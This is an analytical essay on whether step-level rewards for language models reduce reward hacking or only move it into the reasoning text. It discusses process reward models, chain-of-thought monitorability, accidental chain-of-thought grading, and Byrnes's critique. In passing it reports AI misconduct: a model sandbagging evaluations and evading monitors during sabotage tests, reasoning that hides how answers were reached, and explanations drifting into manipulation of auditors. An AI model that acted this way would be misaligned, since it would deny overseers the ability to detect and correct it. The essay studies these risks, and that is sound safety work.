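Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them in turns, five updates at a time. Half of the PRM's training examples were correct reference steps, and the other half came from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM would still detect the generator's older tricks. As the generator improves, the PRM gets harder errors to learn from, and nobody has to label steps by hand.

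Juneja and colleagues then used the PRM to guide larger models' problem solving, with at most five samples per step. They report that accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest PRM baseline, and by 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. But their introduction gives 5.3 points as the maximum, and both figures are hard to recover from the individual scores. The table shows the lead over ReST-MCTS, the best earlier PRM method in the comparison. It covers MATH500, which resembles the training data, and the average of the four other mathematics benchmarks, weighted equally.

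| Model that solves the problems | Lead on MATH500 | Average lead on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.4 | 2.7 |

The average lead over all five benchmarks is about 2.3 points. The paper reports an average of 72.6 for ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B, which looks wrong because the five scores behind it average about 80. Still, with all four models, adversarial training helped on unfamiliar problems but not on familiar ones, which is the pattern the method should produce.

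The results are also relevant to how capable a grader must be compared with the model it grades, since a PRM with 8 billion parameters improved the choices of a model with 120 billion. But the PRM only selected among the larger model's steps and wasn't used as its training reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy would learn to exploit this grader more slowly than an ordinary one.

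Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither model can do better by changing only its own behaviour. At that point the PRM does as well as it can against the generator, which may still fool it part of the time. The researchers don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice.

The larger gap is in detecting unfaithful reasoning. The generator earns a reward only for wrong steps, so the PRM never learns about correct steps that hide how the policy reached its answer. Even a PRM that judged correctness perfectly would miss them.

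### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

The other reply is to stop grading the reasoning. Many current models write a chain of thought (CoT), a private working text, before they act or answer. A developer can then choose what the grader reads during training:

| What the grader reads | What it can penalise | Text under direct pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and results | Visible misconduct, such as editing a test | None of the reasoning |
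| The solution written for the user | Invalid steps in that solution | The solution |
| The chain of thought as well | Plans that the policy writes down | The solution and the private reasoning |

Grading the chain of thought gives the grader the most information. But developers also use the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If a monitor reads the reasoning but its verdicts don't affect the reward, training puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look better to the monitor.

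OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under its guidelines, automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. A developer who follows this guidance can keep step-level rewards for actions or for the written solution, but cannot penalise a plan that appears only in the private reasoning.

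Following the rule has proved difficult. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, published in May 2026, disclosed that graders had read chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite a policy against it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

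These accidents are an uncontrolled natural experiment on the effect of grading the reasoning. OpenAI found no clear drop in monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Access to the reasoning also had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same monitorability score.

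Redwood examined this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer, who had seen a draft and discussed it with OpenAI, mostly agreed, and thought the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the additional concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1 per cent of the attempts that the affected graders scored. Those graders scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the statement would appear in about 15 attempts per million. (The review multiplies these rates and gets a figure ten times higher.) Training could suppress such a rare statement without changing the average monitorability score. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3 per cent chance that it had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

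OpenAI also ran experiments in which deliberately grading the reasoning failed to change certain properties of the text, such as how confident it sounds. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents did, so they are good evidence about those properties. But different properties may respond at different speeds, and the experiments didn't test mentions of a hidden goal.

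A second weakness of withholding the reasoning from graders is that training on outputs can still spill over into the chain of thought, as Redwood Research points out. A model that learns to present neat, harmless solutions may begin to reason in the same style. Models can also inherit uninformative reasoning from earlier models whose outputs they train on. Redwood suspects that both effects could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing only on what graders can read.

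### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. If those figures are right, the earlier study's low scores no longer apply to the strongest models.

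The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. The tests show that it can do this on request, but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

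That limit may not apply to the decline as a whole. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's system card (its technical safety report) as finding lower monitorability on its standard evaluations too. *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, an article in The Stack, quotes the system card as finding a significant drop at most output lengths.

OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is encouraging, and OpenAI's other alignment tests had similar results. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the decrease could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

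The safety overview doesn't explain the decline. Public concern has centred on Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers several times before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further. None of these accounts attributes the decline to step-level rewards, so it isn't evidence that grading steps made the reasoning less informative. But it does show that a developer with a policy against grading the chain of thought can still end up with a model that is harder to monitor.

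OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 OpenAI was evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Evaluating it during training gives OpenAI a chance to notice a decline while it can still change the training.

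## How much the relocation objection proves

People can mean three different things when they object that step-level rewards only move Goodhart failures into the reasoning text.

The weak version:

1. A step score is a proxy for sound reasoning.
2. Every proxy differs somewhere from its goal.
3. So step-level rewards leave a gap between proxy and goal.

The middle version:

1. Outcome rewards allow a certain type of failure.
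2. Some feature of the reasoning text raises step scores without improving the reasoning, and training finds it.
3. So that type of failure persists in the text.

The strong version:

1. At equal optimisation pressure, the total amount of failure is the same under every proxy.
2. Step-level rewards reduce the failures that outcome rewards allow.
3. So they add just as much failure elsewhere, and the developer gains nothing.

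Only the strong version would show that step-level rewards are useless.

### A gap that every reward leaves

The weak version of the objection, that step-level rewards still allow some failures, is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between rewards because it applies to outcome rewards too. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the nature of metrics makes some forms of failure unavoidable, and an outcome reward is also a metric. On the face-mask problem, the outcome reward gave full marks to a solution that said there are two days in a day.

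Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the weak version a precise form. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy can never lower the goal.

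In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preferences if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, a reversal is possible. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic 90 per cent of the time, earns 0.9 and is worth 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

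Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Suppose the available policies include some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because rewards are directions in the space of policies, as in the film-editing example, and unless two of them point the same way, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

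For a finite set of policies, by contrast, unhackable pairs of reward functions that rank the policies differently exist whenever the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which the original theorem left out.

The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A model that writes texts of limited length fits this description if the state is everything written so far. However, the impossibility proof requires a set of policies that includes every small change to at least one of its policies. A network with a few billion parameters can't make every small change to the probabilities of all possible texts, so the infinite set of policies it can reach doesn't meet this requirement. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such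 a set that allows an unhackable pair and one that doesn't, so the theorem is suggestive but not conclusive for real language models.

Where the relocation objection applies, it applies to both outcome and step-level rewards. Suppose the goal is to reach correct answers by sound reasoning. One policy solves 60 per cent of problems, always soundly, and another solves 70 per cent, but only half of those soundly. The outcome reward gives the second policy a higher score, even though that policy meets the goal on only 35 per cent of problems. A step grader that overrates a certain style would rank some other pair of policies in the wrong order.

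The theorem also doesn't show how large the reversals are or whether they will occur in training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackable rewards are far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition even counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training is unlikely to find, just as, in their example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't happen to solve climate change.

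A developer may need only a narrower guarantee, that training won't leave her with a worse policy than the one she started with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves something close to this. Under its assumptions, a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, a reference policy and the repaired proxy's optimal policy.

### Stopping while both rewards rise

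Optimising a proxy can be harmless even if a gap remains between the proxy and the goal. In about four fifths of the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward never fell, although most of the proxies differed from the goal. Their early-stopping rule is meant for the other fifth, where it did fall.

To use the rule, the developer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and goal. If training moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy reward rises by |R| cos φ per unit of distance, where |R| is the length of the proxy's arrow. The goal may point up to θ further away, and it falls if training moves at more than 90 degrees to it. Training is therefore safe while φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently while

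proxy gain per unit of distance ≥ |R| sin θ

The developer stops when the gain drops below this value.

In the simplified film-editing example, the proxy gives 2 points for a turn of looking and 1 for a turn of editing, while the goal gives 1 for looking and 2 for editing. The angle between them is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is √5 × 0.6, or 1.34. Until the agent has used all 60 turns, the proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance. After that, the agent can only swap editing for looking, and the gain drops to 0.71. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at 33 turns of looking and 27 of editing, where the goal reaches its peak of 87.

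The rule is pessimistic because it guards against every goal within the angle. Suppose the true goal gives 3 points for looking and 2 for editing, and so is only 7 degrees from the proxy. Training to the end would earn 180 points, but a developer who knows only the 37-degree limit would stop at the same place as before, with 153.

When Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule with a valid limit, it prevented every drop in true reward but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. If the limit is too low, the policy may do as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements. For a step grader, that would mean having people grade a sample of solutions. They also found smaller drops for agents that give less weight to later rewards, which fits the results for MONA.

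### Whether the amount of failure is constant

The strong version of the relocation objection assumes that total failure is the same under every proxy. Skalse and colleagues' theorem is about whether two rankings can disagree, not how much a policy loses, so it doesn't establish that assumption. Even regressional failure, which occurs with every inexact metric, varies in size with the noise.

Cases where a policy replaces one exploit with another don't show that the total amount of failure stays constant, because the new exploit can be larger or smaller than the old one. Such replacements are common, which may make the premise seem plausible. In PURE, for example, a program that caught repeated text led the policy to repeat itself in different words.

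Since the premise covers every proxy, a single counterexample refutes it. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 samples, replacing one noisy grade with sixteen independent ones reduced the winner's shortfall in quality from 1.79 to 0.34. The noise cancelled out without reappearing elsewhere. An objector could reply that real graders' errors are correlated, and limit the premise to policies trained on such graders.

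A counterexample to that narrower premise needs a training experiment with the same starting policy, problems and optimisation pressure under both rewards. People must then check the solutions against the whole goal and look for unexpected failures, or they could miss a failure that had moved. The difference in total failures must also be too large to be due to chance.

*ScalePRM* comes close to showing that step-level rewards reduce total failure. The policy trained on a PRM with written rationales gave 3.8 more right answers per hundred attempts than the one trained on exact answer checks. But the researchers checked only final answers. If the PRM-trained policy also reached 3.8 more right answers per hundred by unsound reasoning, total failure would be equal. The experiment can't rule this out, but it would be an odd result of training with a grader that rejects unsound steps.

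Failures were less likely to go unnoticed in the Camera Dropbox experiment with MONA, because the researchers could classify each episode. The agent trained with MONA nearly always behaved as intended, while ordinary training usually led to hacking, so almost no failures were left that could have been relocated. This result, from a small grid world with an accurate forecast, is enough to refute the claim that step-level rewards always move failures instead of reducing them, but it doesn't show that developers can achieve the same with language models.

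Step-level rewards can also increase the total amount of failure. In PURE, training on summed step scores reduced accuracy below its starting level, while training on exact answer checks raised it. The strong version of the objection is therefore too optimistic in one respect, because it implies that switching to step-level rewards will not increase total failure.

### Which failures have somewhere to go

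The middle version of the relocation objection holds only where the text has a feature that the failure can move to, so it can be right about one type of failure and wrong about another. Independent grading noise has no such feature. Extremal and causal failures can move to length, phrasing and step boundaries, so the middle version is largely right about them. Some of these failures don't arise with an exact answer check. Whether a policy tampers with later grades depends mainly on how training credits those grades to earlier actions, not on how much text is graded. There is too little evidence to decide whether the middle version is right about strategic gaming.

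Even where the middle version is right, it does not show whether the new failure is better for the developer than the old one.

### Byrnes's "shell game"

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, makes a version of the relocation objection and then examines how much it proves. He imagines an AI that works on cheaper laser sensors for cars. It thinks, prints a proposed step for people to check, and then thinks about the next step. The printouts look like a process to someone who reads only them, but each is the outcome of thinking that nobody observed, so Byrnes finds calling the system process-based "almost a shell game". He also suspected that supporters of process-based supervision were confusing a plan to supervise the printouts with a hope that nothing more dangerous was going on behind them.

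The relocation objection is right that step-level grading still grades outcomes. A process reward model that grades a line of mathematics is grading the outcome of the computation that produced that line. But a developer may benefit from judging shorter pieces of work, because less can go wrong unseen in each.

Byrnes was objecting to the essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun. After a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who had written about a related proposal, he concluded that he had misunderstood Karnofsky's version. In that version, the AI may think unobserved for hours, as long as it has no contact with the outside world during that time. People audit some of its proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and each audit updates only the thinking since the previous step. Byrnes later added MONA to his title because it is the same idea under a new name.

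Byrnes concludes that rewarding steps without using their outcomes solves a narrow problem. Under ordinary training, an AI might acquire a little money or influence without anyone noticing and do better at its task as a result, which would make it more likely to do the same again. If training never uses what happened after a step, it can't reinforce this behaviour. Byrnes accepts that a different failure remains, because training rewards steps that look better to auditors than they are. The AI's explanations could gradually turn into subtle manipulation, or into disinformation where auditors can't check the facts. But he considers this "much less bad" than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape, so by his account the developer still gains.

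He still isn't interested in using the method for now, for two other reasons. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. To predict an auditor's verdict, an AI has to predict the consequences the auditor cares about, and it may itself come to have preferences about the long-term future. If it acts on those preferences in an unfamiliar situation, people may be too late to correct it.

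The other reason is lost ability. Suppose the AI says it is unsure about laser safety rules and proposes buying the official standard for 225 dollars. The auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure, so training favours requests that look informative to her, which may not be the ones that would help the AI. Byrnes thinks the loss of ability could be large enough to keep such a system from doing anything significant.

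Neither goal misgeneralisation nor lost ability supports the relocation objection. As Byrnes concedes, goals can also misgeneralise under outcome rewards, perhaps more badly. Lost ability is a drawback of the method rather than a Goodhart failure that has moved. Byrnes also says his views assume a particular design for future AI and may not apply to language models, and he worries that his complaints have good answers that he missed by not looking hard enough.

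### Comparing a moved failure with the original

Byrnes compares failures by how much harm they do. A developer also needs to know how common each failure is, how easily people detect it and how much it costs to repair. A rough estimate of the total cost is

N × [d · c + (1 − d) · h]

where N is the number of failures, d is the share that people detect, c is the cost of correcting a detected failure and h is the harm from a missed one. The numbers in this table are invented.

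| Failure | N per 1,000 solutions | d | c | h | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from unsound reasoning | 50 | 0.10 | 1 | 5 | 230 |
| Padding with empty steps | 100 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Sound-looking text that hides how the policy got its answer | 10 | 0.05 | 20 | 100 | 960 |

Counting failures is a poor way to judge whether a move was worthwhile. If step-level rewards replace the unsound reasoning with padding, failures become twice as common, but the total harm falls by more than half. If they replace it with text that hides the source of the answer, failures fall by four fifths, but the total harm quadruples.

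Whether a developer detects a failure depends partly on what else they measure. Anyone who reads a reply of "Happy Birthday." to a mathematics problem will notice the failure. But the trained policy in *Reward Under Attack* wrote elaborate solutions, so the sign of failure was their low accuracy. A developer without an answer key would have had to read the solutions to find the errors.

Fixing the cause of a failure can take little work and last. *ScalePRM* stopped policies from appending unrelated solutions by allowing nothing after the boxed answer. PURE's repetition detector also took little work, but the policy got around it, so the total work of that repair includes whatever the developer has to try next.

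Manheim, who writes about metrics for organisations, suggests asking how quickly a metric gives feedback, what it costs, whether people can observe manipulation and who can change the underlying data. Step scores give faster feedback than an outcome reward, but they cost more than an exact answer check, and the policy writes the text that determines its grade. Manheim also recommends imagining how people could game a metric before adopting it. A developer could do this for a step grader by scoring padded, finely split and empty solutions before training.

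### When the graded text is also the evidence

The objectors' best argument is that step-level rewards put pressure on the text people read to find failures. Raters noticed the error in the face-mask solution because the model had written that there are two days in a day. If training on step scores taught the policy to leave out that sentence and still get 12 in the same way, the answer would be no worse, but raters would lose the sentence that revealed the error. A policy that learns to leave out such clues also makes its other failures harder to find, which can do far more harm than a wrong answer.

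Suppose an outcome-trained policy has 50 serious failures per 1,000 attempts, and readers catch 80 per cent of them. They catch 40 and miss 10. Switching to step-level rewards halves the failures to 25, but the text becomes less informative and readers catch only half. They now catch 12.5 and miss 12.5. A developer who counts only the failures that readers catch sees a fall from 40 to 12.5 and may think the policy is much safer, although readers miss more failures than before. In this example, the switch reduces missed failures only if readers catch more than 60 per cent.

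How often step grading has this effect is uncertain. OpenAI found no clear drop in monitorability after graders accidentally read some chains of thought, though that is weak evidence about rare statements. The argument also matters less when nobody relies on the text to learn why a model acted, as with a proof that readers can check themselves.

One reply is to grade actions or a written summary, but not the private reasoning. In the example, if failures fall to 25 and readers still catch 80 per cent of them, readers miss 5. Failures may fall less because the grader reads less, but even if 35 remain, readers miss 7, fewer than the original 10.

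The reply requires a model that writes private reasoning separately from its solution. Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. graded solutions from models that wrote no separate reasoning, so there was no private reasoning to leave ungraded. Training on the summary can still affect the private reasoning indirectly. The middle version of the objection also still applies to the summary, which can become more convincing than the work behind it. A user who sees only the summary can't compare it with the private reasoning, though an overseer can.
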